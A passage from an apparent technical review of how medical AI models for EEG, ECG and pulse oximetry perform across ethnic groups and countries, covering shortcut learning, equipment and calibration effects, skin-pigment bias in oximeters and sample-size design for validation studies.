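For one healthy patient's recording, the shortcut classifier estimated a 76% chance of abnormality with the average reference, 14% with the electrode at the top of the head as the reference, and 19% with the ears as the reference. The control classifier's estimates were between 32% and 36% with all three references. Across the test set, switching the reference changed the shortcut classifier's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control.

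In this artificial case, removing the part of the features that tracked the reference eliminated the shortcut with no measurable loss of accuracy. The fix was harder with real ECGs from PTB-XL, a German collection. At one site, 82% of the recordings from one machine were normal, compared with 29% from another, and the machines also differed in the years and patients they covered. Removing the machine-related part of the features worked for one ECG model with almost no loss of performance. For another, it lowered AUROC by 0.039 because the same part also carried information about disease. Transfer between countries looks more like the ECG case, since the equipment and the patients change together.

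All three studies of the Rawalpindi data use the same 185 test recordings, so they are not independent evidence about Pakistani patients. With a test set this small, if the measured balanced accuracy is 0.62, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.55 to 0.69.

### Five foundation models on Korean dementia recordings

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) used 1,187 recordings from Chung-Ang University Hospital in Seoul. The task was to distinguish people with normal cognition (459 recordings), mild cognitive impairment (417) and dementia (311).

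Zare froze five foundation models and trained simple classifiers on their features, using other Korean recordings. The test therefore shows whether features learned mostly from Western recordings are useful for Korean patients, but not whether a dementia classifier trained on Western patients would work on Korean ones.

For comparison, Zare trained the same kinds of classifier on features that EEG researchers have calculated by formula for decades, including the share of the signal in each frequency band, how quickly the signal changes and how evenly it is spread across frequencies. The table gives AUROCs for the Korean task and three Western ones. Values are comparable only within a column, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

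| Features | Dementia staging, Seoul | Alzheimer's or healthy, Greece | Seizure or not, Boston | Awake or asleep, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formulas | 0.734 | 0.806 | 0.700 | 0.686 |
| BIOT | 0.677 | 0.836 | 0.875 | Not tested |
| CBraMod | 0.669 | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.683 |
| REVE | 0.568 | 0.828 | 0.793 | 0.623 |
| EEGMamba | 0.537 | 0.803 | 0.761 | 0.681 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 | 0.753 | 0.792 | 0.581 |

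All five models did worse than the simple formulas in Seoul, by 6 to 21 percentage points, and LaBraM and EEGMamba barely beat guessing. In Boston all five did better than the formulas, although BIOT had an unfair advantage because its pretraining included those recordings. The models didn't always beat the formulas on Western patients, though. None did on the Dutch sleep recordings, and two of the five fell short in Greece. Neither the seizure nor the sleep task included Asian patients, so the results don't show how the models would do on those tasks in Asia.

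Some patients in Seoul had more than one recording, and the public data don't identify these patients, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. Zare repeated the comparison on 172 recordings that the hospital had marked as free of this overlap. The simple formulas scored 0.717 and REVE scored 0.565, so the overlap doesn't explain why REVE scored lower.

### What the negative controls add

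A model can score well for reasons other than useful pretraining. Zare used four negative controls, each of which removes one supposed cause of the score to test whether the score falls, as it should if that cause was responsible.

One control replaced the simple formulas with a richer set that included measures of how closely pairs of channels vary together. On the Greek Alzheimer's task, the richer set scored 0.835 and REVE scored 0.828, so REVE's lead disappeared. A model can look strong merely because it is compared with a weak baseline. In Seoul, the richer set scored 0.736, nearly the same as the simple set.

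Another control replaced REVE's pretrained weights with random numbers, which should make the model perform worse if pretraining had taught it something about EEGs. AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 in Boston but rose from 0.57 to 0.67 in Seoul. Pretraining on more than 60,000 hours of EEG had apparently made the features worse for this task in Seoul.

Zare also retrained the classifier on shuffled labels, because a classifier with thousands of features and few patients can find patterns that arise by chance. If the testing is sound, the score on shuffled labels should be close to 0.5. On the Boston data, it fell from 0.793 to 0.502. Zare didn't run this control on the Korean diagnoses.

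The last control tests most directly whether Western knowledge transfers. Zare adapted REVE on Western recordings with diagnostic labels, then used it on the Korean ones. A second version was adapted the same way but with scrambled labels, so it could not learn anything true about disease from them. The correct labels made no visible difference. The version with correct labels scored 0.8397 on the two-group Korean task and 0.707 on the three-group task, compared with 0.8392 and 0.704 for the scrambled version. Zare calls this a descriptive comparison only, because the training schedules and classifier settings were not fully matched.

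The scrambled version's score of 0.704 is also odd because it is far above frozen REVE's 0.57 on the same three-group task. False labels can't explain that gap, but a difference in units might. Zare standardized the recordings in every other task but gave the frozen models the Korean voltages in volts, without rescaling. The adapted versions received microvolts. Scalp voltages are typically a few hundred-thousandths of a volt, whereas EEG models are usually designed for inputs scaled to around 1. Most of the simple formulas are ratios, so the choice of unit doesn't affect them.

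The frozen models' poor results in Seoul may therefore partly reflect input values that were too small for them to use properly. This explanation is unproven, because Zare mentions the units only as a reason not to compare the adapted and frozen versions, which also used different classifiers. It also doesn't fully explain why the random version of REVE did better on the same small inputs, although the wrong scale could impair a network tuned to a different scale more than an untuned one. Rerunning the frozen models on standardized Korean recordings would show whether scale was a cause. Until someone does this, the Korean result is weak evidence that the models' features fail on Korean patients.

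Zare's verdict doesn't depend on the Korean data. Zare credited a model's pretraining only if the model beat the best simple features by more than chance could explain, did so on recordings unlike those it was pretrained on, and passed the other controls. No model met all these conditions on any of the six tasks. REVE came closest on the Boston seizure task, where it led the strongest competitor by 5.4 points, but the plausible range for that lead included zero (−0.4 to 11.2).

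### Models that recognize the dataset

Zare also trained classifiers to tell whether a recording came from the Greek dataset or the Korean one. All five models separated the two datasets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The score stayed the same when Zare compressed the features to 50 numbers, and also when Zare used 88 recordings from each dataset, so neither the number of features nor the larger size of the Korean dataset explains the result. The score fell to about 0.5 when Zare shuffled the dataset labels.

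The Greek and Korean datasets also differ in equipment, electrode processing, mains frequency and diagnoses, so Zare does not claim the result proves that Greek and Korean brains produce different EEGs. The difference in scale alone could have made the datasets trivial to tell apart. For REVE, Zare removed the frequencies above 40 Hz, which include the mains hum, and standardized each four-second segment. The AUROC was still above 0.999, so some other difference must be enough to identify the dataset.

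The most useful check compared two Western datasets. REVE's features separated the Greek recordings from an American set of people with and without Parkinson's disease just as perfectly as they separated Greek from South Korean recordings. The separation between Greece and South Korea is therefore not evidence of a special divide between Western and Asian patients. Even when features identify a recording's source, a diagnosis may not rely on it, as the Rawalpindi experiments with different references showed.

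### A "cross-population" test within one country

In *Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers*, Rasmussen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on some groups of people with and without Parkinson's disease and tested them on others. All five groups, 285 people in total, are American (from New Mexico, Iowa, San Diego, Portland and South Dakota), although the paper's title includes the phrase "cross-population framework". The study therefore can't show whether a model works in another country, but it does show how much accuracy can vary between hospitals in the same country.

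In the table, the "simplest guess" is the accuracy of giving everyone in a group that group's more common label. The other columns show the accuracy of networks that were trained without data from that group and used all the EEG channels.

| Test group | People | Simplest guess | Trained on one other group (average) | Trained on all four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 56 | 52% | 57% | 57% |
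| Iowa | 122 | 66% | 70% | 77% |
| San Diego | 31 | 52% | 62% | 65% |
| Portland | 59 | 64% | 67% | 73% |
| South Dakota | 17 | 76% | 82% | 82% |

Networks trained on a single group beat the simplest guess by only 3 to 10 percentage points. Rasmussen and colleagues emphasize a best accuracy of 94.1%, but this means the networks classified 16 of 17 people correctly in South Dakota, where 13 of the 17 had Parkinson's disease. Those networks used three training groups and eight selected channels. When the team added the fourth group, accuracy fell to 14 of 17.

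Networks trained on the San Diego group did fairly well on the other groups, but networks trained on the other groups did worse on San Diego's. The groups' recordings used different amplifiers, numbers of electrodes and reference points, and the severity of the patients' symptoms varied. A classifier correctly identified which of the five groups a recording belonged to more than 90% of the time.

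These American results are a useful baseline for judging tests in Asia. A Parkinson's model from one American hospital barely beats the simplest guess at another, so an equally poor score in Lahore or Seoul would not be enough evidence that ethnicity or nationality was the cause.

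## Do ECG and pulse-oximetry models work across ethnic groups?

ECG models have mostly kept their accuracy across ethnic groups, including in a recent test in Nigeria. In Pakistan, the same model ranked patients well but missed most of the sick ones because its threshold was too high for the local recordings. Pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with dark skin, and a model that uses their readings can pass on the error even if its training data are diverse.

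### Open ECG collections by country

Doctors order ECGs much more often than EEGs, so the open collections are larger and come from more places.

| Collection | Country | ECGs | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | United States (Boston) | About 800,000 | About 160,000 |
| CODE-15% | Brazil | 345,779 | 233,770 |
| Shaoxing and Ningbo hospitals | China | 45,152 | 45,152 |
| PTB-XL | Germany | 21,799 | 18,869 |

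*Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) gives the Brazilian and German figures. The Brazilian collection has about 16 times as many recordings as the German one. The larger of the two Pakistani EEG collections has only about 5,000 recordings.

None of these four collections is South Asian or African. A large open one may still exist, but the audit of PhysioNet found no African datasets of any kind there in July 2023.

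### Racial groups within the United States

The best-known test of an ECG model across racial groups is *Assessing and Mitigating Bias in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Noseworthy and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic. Their network flags people who probably have an ejection fraction of 35% or less, which means the heart is pumping weakly. Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pushes out. The network's predictions are checked against echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. About 96% of the patients in its training data were non-Hispanic white.

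*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* is a newer comparison that includes calibration. It tested EchoNext-Mini, a model for detecting several kinds of structural heart disease, on American data from MIMIC-IV. The table shows both results, but the two models' AUROCs are not comparable because the models have different tasks.

| Group | Mayo model: patients | Mayo model: AUROC | EchoNext-Mini: cases | EchoNext-Mini: AUROC | EchoNext-Mini: calibration slope |
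|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44,524 | 0.931 | 31,775 | 0.786 | 0.93 |
| Black | 651 | 0.937 | 6,053 | 0.802 | 0.97 |
| Hispanic | 331 | 0.937 | 2,116 | 0.778 | 0.89 |
| Asian | 557 | 0.961 | 1,486 | 0.806 | 0.98 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 223 | 0.938 | Not separate | | |

A calibration slope of 1 means that the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, so the model overstates high risks and understates low ones. The slopes for the four racial groups differed by at most 0.09, less than the difference between people under 65 (0.91) and those aged 80 or older (0.79). Calibration also depends on whether the model overestimates everyone's risk, which the slope doesn't measure.

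Noseworthy and colleagues also trained a network to infer race from the ECG. Its AUROC was 0.84 for identifying Black patients and 0.76 for white patients. ECGs evidently contain some information about race, but the heart-pumping model still ranked patients equally well in every group. Even a version trained only on white patients had an AUROC of at least 0.93 in each group.

These results are good evidence about race within one health system, but weaker evidence about other countries.

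Other ECG models have performed worse in some groups. *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* mentions a model for predicting heart failure that was less accurate in young Black women. In *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram*, a model for amyloidosis, in which protein deposits stiffen the heart, had an AUROC of at least 0.81 in Black and white patients but 0.66 in Hispanic patients. The plausible range for Hispanic patients was 0.42 to 0.90, so the model may have worked as well for them as for the other groups, or no better than guessing.

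### The Mayo model in Nigeria and Pakistan

Heart failure is a leading cause of death among pregnant women and new mothers, and northern Nigeria has the highest reported rate of pregnancy-induced heart failure. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* (Adedinsewo, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial versions of the Mayo model on 1,820 women in four countries who were pregnant or had given birth within the past year. Both versions are designed to detect an ejection fraction of 40% or less, and both were trained only on Mayo patients, about 94,000 for the older version and 676,579 for the newer one.

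| Place | Women | With weak pumping | ECG machine | AUROC, older version | AUROC, newer version | Cases the newer version found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 576 | 20 | GE | 0.929 | 0.997 | 17 of 17 |
| Israel | 675 | 20 | GE | 0.860 | 0.902 | 9 of 19 |
| Florida | 145 | 48 | GE | 0.872 | 0.882 | 32 of 48 |
| Georgia (US) | 139 | 24 | Philips | 0.801 | 0.876 | 18 of 24 |
| Pakistan | 234 | 18 | Bionet | 0.801 | 0.887 | 4 of 18 |

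A sixth site, in North Dakota, had only two cases. The last column leaves out ECGs that the software rejected for poor quality, including those from three of the Nigerian women with weak hearts. If those three count as missed, the model found 17 of 20, or 85%. That is still better than at the sites in Florida and Georgia, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

In Pakistan, the newer version's AUROC was about the same as in Florida and Georgia, so it ranked the women about as well there. But at the preset threshold it detected only four of the 18 women with weak hearts, with no false alarms among the other 209. This could happen if the model's scores for Pakistani women were too low overall. Adedinsewo and colleagues also suspect a poorly calibrated threshold.

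South Asian ancestry is only one possible reason for the low scores. Pakistan was the only site with Bionet machines, and the voltages in the exported files did not match the printed ECGs, so the team rescaled them. Doctors there judged the ejection fraction by eye, sometimes with a handheld scanner. The women also came from a registry of pregnant women without symptoms, so any disease may have been harder to detect.

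The threshold may be wrong for young women in general. Patients in the newer version's training data were 65 years old on average. The model also missed more than half of the cases in Israel, where the machines were the same make as in Nigeria. Only 18 Pakistani patients had the condition, which is far too few to settle the matter, and the true sensitivity in Pakistan could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 48%.

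### A disease that Western data lack

Chagas disease is a parasitic infection spread by insects, mainly in Latin America. More than 8 million people have it, and in many countries fewer than one in ten of them have a diagnosis. It can damage the heart years after infection, and the damage often changes the ECG. A blood test can confirm the infection, but clinics can't test everyone, so an ECG model could help decide whom to test first.

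PhysioNet made this the subject of its annual competition in 2025, and 111 teams entered. Reyna and colleagues, who organised it, supplied three sets of training data:

- In CODE-15%, patients reported whether they had Chagas disease. Some infected people don't know it, so an unknown number of the "negative" labels are wrong.
- In SaMi-Trop, a smaller Brazilian set with 1,631 ECGs, blood tests had confirmed the disease in every patient.
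- In the German PTB-XL, the organisers assumed that nobody had it, because the disease doesn't normally spread in Europe. Nobody tested this assumption.

The German recordings have 500 readings a second and the Brazilian training sets have 400, so a model could learn to treat the higher rate as a sign of being healthy. A model relying on this shortcut would not have won the competition, because all the hidden test recordings were Brazilian.

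The organisers assumed that a clinic can test 5% of its patients, and scored each model by the share of all infected patients who were in the 5% it ranked highest. Choosing patients at random would score about 0.05.

| Hidden test set | Median team | Winning team |
|---|---|---|
| REDS-II | 0.275 | 0.468 |
| SaMi-Trop 3 | 0.236 | 0.376 |
| ELSA-Brasil | 0.100 | 0.125 |

Reyna and colleagues consider ELSA-Brasil the best guide to a national screening campaign. About 280 of its 13,739 participants had the disease. If a clinic used the winning model to choose 687 participants for blood tests, it would find about 35 of those cases, compared with 14 if it chose people at random. That improvement is useful, but the clinic would still miss about seven in eight people with the disease.

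The median score on ELSA-Brasil was less than half that on REDS-II, although all the patients were Brazilian and the organisers had adjusted both test sets so that about 2% of patients were infected. ELSA-Brasil's participants had fewer symptoms, and the two test sets were recorded on different ECG machines.

Western recordings may still help with part of the task, by teaching a model general features of the ECG. *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms* (Stenhede and Ranjbar, 2026) first trained a model to predict blood-test results from ECGs in the American MIMIC-IV-ECG dataset. The model still needed fine-tuning on Brazilian patients to learn what Chagas disease looks like. It came fifth in the competition it entered, with an average score of 0.269 against the winner's 0.323.

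### How a pulse oximeter works, and why pigment affects it

A pulse oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through a finger. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs more red light when it has no oxygen and more infrared light when it does. Skin and bone absorb a steady amount of each, while absorption by the arteries rises and falls with the heartbeat. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC). It then divides one result by the other:

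R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

Manufacturers test the blood of healthy volunteers to work out how R corresponds to oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. In a common textbook approximation, saturation is 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.5 means a saturation of 97.5% and an R of 1 means 85%.

Pigment would not change R if it dimmed all red wavelengths equally, because AC_red and DC_red would fall by the same proportion. But the light-emitting diodes in ordinary oximeters emit a range of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more. The red light that gets through dark skin therefore has a slightly longer average wavelength, which oxygen-poor blood absorbs less strongly. This makes R too low and the saturation reading too high. If pigment lowered R by 6%, the formula would overestimate a true saturation of 97.5% by 0.75 percentage points and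 one of 85% by 1.5 points, so the error would grow as the patient's oxygen level fell.

*Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) attributes the bias to this spread of wavelengths. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found in experiments on live pigs that pigment made the red signal respond less to changes in oxygen. Lasers emit almost a single wavelength. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study of a prototype, found almost no difference between people with dark and light skin. Better hardware could therefore solve much of the problem.

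### Missed cases of low oxygen

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) drew wide attention to this bias. It compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients in Michigan. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of readings from White patients. The study used recorded race and did not measure skin colour.

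*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip oximeters on 903 intensive-care patients in England. The devices were of the kind the National Health Service had given to Covid patients at home. At the same true oxygen saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

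Even a small overestimate matters, because many patients are close to the threshold at which they should seek help. The health service told people at home to call for advice at 94% or below. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters wrongly showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings on light skin, depending on the device, and in 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. The choice of device evidently matters a lot too, since the best one missed a smaller share of cases on dark skin than the worst one did on light skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin, as expected when readings are too high.

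### The rules on pulse oximeters

The current international standard requires manufacturers to test an oximeter on only ten people, who can have any skin tone. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a stricter test in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which recommends at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups. The average error should differ between groups by less than 1.5 percentage points when the true saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 percentage points when it is between 70% and 85%.

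Martin and colleagues suggest that the 1.5-point limit may be too lenient. They have a good case, because the differences in their study were within that limit and still led to many more missed cases among people with dark skin.

The FDA's proposal is still a draft, and it will not be binding even when final. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as "under construction". In October 2026 the agency moved the final version up to its second tier of priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The draft also excludes general wellness products (Healthcare IT News, *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*), so it would not apply to a watch sold for fitness rather than medical use.

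### How a model inherits the error

A hospital warning system might alert a nurse when a patient's oximeter reading is 92% or lower. If two patients both have a true saturation of 92%, but the oximeter shows 92% for the one with light skin and 93% for the one with dark skin, the nurse gets an alert for only the first.

More training data from patients with dark skin won't necessarily fix this, because the labels may contain the same error. In sleep apnoea, for example, people repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too little during sleep, and a common rule counts a breathing disturbance only if the oximeter reading falls by at least 4 points. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes how Azarbarzin and colleagues checked this rule in two large American studies. The share of disturbances that met it was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one study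 and 20% lower in the other.

Suppose a White person and a Black person each have 30 breathing disturbances an hour. If half of the White person's disturbances count, their score is 15, the usual cut-off for moderate apnoea. If 20% fewer of the Black person's disturbances count, their score is 12, which is mild. A model trained on such scores would learn to predict 12 for the Black person, and it would look accurate in any test that treated such scores as correct.

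Azarbarzin and colleagues found the problem because they had measurements that don't depend on oxygen. A severity score based on heart rate showed no comparable racial difference. In Black participants, it was also associated with later heart disease or death, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with either.

A model trained to predict deaths rather than oximeter-based scores might learn to compensate for some of the bias. It might not need race as an input, since *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. But race is only a rough guide to skin colour, especially among South Asians, so an accurate sensor would be a better solution.

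### Smartwatches and other wearables

Wearables use PPG mostly to measure the pulse. Skin pigment should affect this less than it affects oxygen readings, because heart rate depends on the timing of the pulses and not on a ratio of two colours of light. In *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (2020), Bent and colleagues tested several devices on 53 people with a wide range of skin tones. Accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone, but errors were about 30% larger during activity than at rest. With so few people, the study could have missed a small difference between skin tones.

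Newer PPG models are designed to detect much more from the shape of each pulse, such as whether someone has a particular disease. Apple's researchers trained one on data from about 141,000 people in a US study of Apple Watch owners. PaPaGei, an open model, was trained on data from American intensive-care patients, participants in an American sleep study and surgical patients in Seoul. Both models' training data therefore probably include few South Asians or Africans.

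The PaPaGei paper compares its model's performance across skin tones. Such comparisons require data that record skin tone along with the signal. *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* provides skin-tone measurements for acute-care patients.

### Why ECG models may transfer better

The Mayo model did much better in Nigeria than the Temple-trained EEG networks did in Rawalpindi. One possible reason is that hospitals around the world record and label ECGs more consistently than EEGs. Technicians place ECG electrodes in standard positions, and the machine calculates the 12 leads by fixed formulas. EEG laboratories choose their own reference, and that choice alone lowered one network's balanced accuracy by 0.11. The label for weak pumping comes from an ultrasound measurement, whereas a neurologist judges whether an EEG is "abnormal". The newer Mayo model was also trained on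 more than 200 times as many patients as there are recordings in the Temple collection.

Other ECG models with clear labels fit this explanation. In *Electrocardiographic sex index*, a network that identified a patient's sex had an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.96 in each of five American racial groups. Different equipment can still reduce performance, as it may have done in Pakistan. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) warns of "catastrophic performance drops" at hospitals with different ECG machines.

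Hearts may also differ less between populations than brains do, but models of the heart don't always transfer well. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a heart-MRI model, trained mostly on White patients, that misclassified heart failure more than six times as often in Chinese patients as in White ones.

Researchers could test the first hypothesis by training an ECG model on only a few thousand patients, using doctors' opinions as labels instead of ultrasound measurements. If the model lost as much accuracy abroad as EEG models do, the amount of data and the quality of the labels would explain most of the ECG's advantage. If it still worked well there, the explanation would more likely be the standard recording procedure or the heart itself.

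## How should the gap between populations be measured?

To measure the gap between two populations, researchers should run the same unchanged model on representative patients from both and judge it by the same diagnostic standard. To explain the gap, they also have to vary the patients, the equipment and the labels separately. None of the EEG studies described so far did all of this.

### Testing a finished model

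Suppose a hospital in Lucknow wants to test the Temple-trained screening model. Before collecting any results, its team locks the model, the threshold and the software that prepares the signal. It then runs the model on every recording and plots the scores, as Riley and colleagues recommend. The plot could reveal a processing error, such as a mix-up between volts and microvolts, before anyone looks at the diagnoses. If the threshold proves wrong for Lucknow, the team can choose a new one but must test it on different patients.

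The simplest way to get representative patients is to include everyone referred for an EEG, in order of arrival. Existing datasets often cover too narrow a group. UK Biobank, an example from Riley and colleagues, includes only people aged 40 to 69, so it can't show how well a model works for anyone younger or older. The team should also keep noisy recordings and recordings that neurologists disagree about, which the Rawalpindi team left out.

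Neurologists in Lucknow and Philadelphia then label the same recordings without seeing the model's scores or each other's labels. Comparing their labels shows how much of a drop in sensitivity comes from different ideas of what counts as abnormal. Neither group is automatically right, because neurologists in Philadelphia rarely see epilepsy caused by tapeworm, and both groups could miss patients whose epilepsy becomes clear only months later.

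The team reports AUROC, calibration, sensitivity and specificity for each patient group, with a 95% confidence interval for each figure. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the standard Wilson formula for the sensitivity and specificity intervals, and recalculates AUROC on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to get its interval. If hospitals haven't agreed on a threshold, the team can report errors at several, as *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) did at three.

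Measuring calibration requires a curve of observed against predicted risk, because an average can hide errors. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 new patients. It predicted the total number of deaths almost exactly but overestimated the risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%.

Ordinary hospitals can audit models for reliability and fairness. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit of two models that help doctors decide when to discuss end-of-life care. The team first calculated the sample size, then asked clinicians to label the cases and compared errors by sex and ethnicity. One model tended to miss cases more often among Hispanic men whose race was recorded as "Other".

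### How many patients a test needs

Only ill patients provide information about sensitivity. The number needed to estimate it comes from a formula in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error. To estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 percentage points, the team needs 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or 196 ill patients. If 3% of people are ill, it has to recruit about 6,500 people to find them.

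Comparing two groups takes a larger sample than measuring one. The table uses 80% power, so a real difference of the stated size would produce a statistically significant result four times in five.

| Aim | Ill patients | People to recruit if 20% are ill | People to recruit if 3% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 points | 196 | 980 | 6,500 |
| Detect a fall from 85% to 75% | 250 in each group | 1,250 in each group | 8,300 in each group |
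| Detect a fall from 85% to 80% | 905 in each group | 4,500 in each group | 30,000 in each group |

Most tests outside the West are much smaller. The Rawalpindi test set has 90 abnormal recordings. A comparison of two groups of that size could reliably detect only a fall of about 18 points or more, such as from 85% to 67%. The Pakistani test of the Mayo ECG model included only 18 women with weak hearts.

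The team could save money by recruiting at a specialist clinic, where more people are ill, but those patients may have more severe disease that is easier to detect. It could also save money by having doctors examine everyone the model flags and only a random tenth of the rest, but this gives a much less precise estimate of sensitivity. Of 195 ill people, a model with a sensitivity of 85% would miss about 29, and the doctors would find about three of them. If they happened to find one, the team would estimate the sensitivity at 94%, and if they found six, at 73%.

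Checking many groups also increases the sample size needed. With ten comparisons, at least one will often look significant by chance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With this correction for ten comparisons, the number of ill patients needed in each group to detect a fall from 85% to 75% rises from 250 to about 425.

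Calibration can need a larger sample than any other performance measure. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) calculates the sample sizes needed to test a model that predicts which Covid patients will deteriorate in hospital. Estimating the AUROC precisely required 347 patients, but estimating the calibration slope precisely required 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The paper also reports 100 simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated version of the model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the apparent risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the tests. A test that small could easily make a good model look dangerous in a new country.

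A small test can also miss a real problem. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that an audit may find no gap because none exists, because it checked the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the printed result looks the same in all three cases. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares assuming a model is fair until the data show otherwise with assuming it is unfair until the data show otherwise. Small groups often provide too little data to settle the question either way. If a model detects 17 of 20 ill patients (85%), the method's limits are about 72% and 98%, so the test can't show that the true sensitivity is above 75% or that it is below 95%.

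### Designs that separate the causes

A large test measures the gap between populations precisely but doesn't show what causes it. Finding the cause requires comparisons that hold some of the possible causes constant.

| Comparison | Roughly constant | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Two machines on the same patients | Patients, diagnoses | Equipment |
| One type of machine in two countries | Equipment | Patients, staff, labels |
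| Patients of the same age and diagnosis in two countries | Age, diagnosis | Equipment, staff, ancestry, living conditions |
| Migrants and other patients at one hospital | Equipment, staff | Ancestry, upbringing |
| Migrants and people in their country of origin | Ancestry | Equipment, staff, current living conditions |

Recording the same patients on two machines needs the fewest patients of these methods, because each patient serves as their own control. Suppose the model detects 85% of ill patients with one machine and 75% with the other, and its answer differs between machines for 14% of ill patients. About 110 ill patients recorded twice would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power, compared with a total of about 500 if each machine were tested on a separate group. The team should vary which machine comes first, since patients may become drowsy during the second recording.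 It should also repeat the comparison in both countries, because a machine can work less well on some patients than on others, as pulse oximeters do.

Using the same type of machine in Lucknow and Philadelphia prevents equipment differences from affecting the comparison, but the Lucknow patients may still be younger or more severely ill. The team can match each of them with a Philadelphia patient of the same age and diagnosis. However, if a hospital records children on a separate machine, matching by age can reintroduce equipment differences. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore advises that the type of slide scanner in a test set should not depend on patients' age. Matched patients may also not be typical of either hospital, so the team should still use consecutive patients to measure the overall gap.

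Comparisons with migrants help to separate the effects of ancestry and place. Suppose the model is right for 85% of white patients in London, 83% of Indian-born patients at the same hospital and 75% of patients in Lucknow. Ancestry could hardly explain most of the 10-point gap between the London and Lucknow figures, because accuracy is only two points lower for the Indian-born Londoners. If using the London hospital's machine in Lucknow raised accuracy there to 81%, the equipment would account for six of the remaining eight points. But migrants may be younger, healthier or better educated than people who stay, so the team would have to match patients on these factors as well.

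A comparison between countries needs several hospitals in each, because accuracy can also vary widely between hospitals in the same country, as it did for the American Parkinson's models. With several, researchers can check whether the gap between countries is larger than the usual differences within them. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* recommends testing at many locations and over time.

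### Splitting a drop in performance statistically

A team that can't run new experiments can try to use existing data to break down a drop in performance by cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates the effect of having different patients from the effect of a change in how the model's inputs relate to the disease.

Call the original hospital P and the new one Q, and let x be a patient's measured characteristics. R_P(x) is the model's error rate at P for patients with characteristics x, and R_Q(x) is the same for Q. S is an imaginary population made up of the kinds of patients that both hospitals have. E_S means an average over that population, and likewise for E_P and E_Q. The increase in the error rate is then:

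E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first and last terms on the right measure the effect of the hospitals having different patients. The middle term compares the two hospitals on the same mix of patients, so it measures the changed link. In an invented example, x records only whether a patient is under 30.

| | Under 30 | 30 or older | Overall error |
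|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients, Philadelphia | 20% | 80% | |
| Share of patients, Rawalpindi | 80% | 20% | |
| Error rate, Philadelphia | 30% | 15% | 18% |
| Error rate, Rawalpindi | 35% | 20% | 32% |

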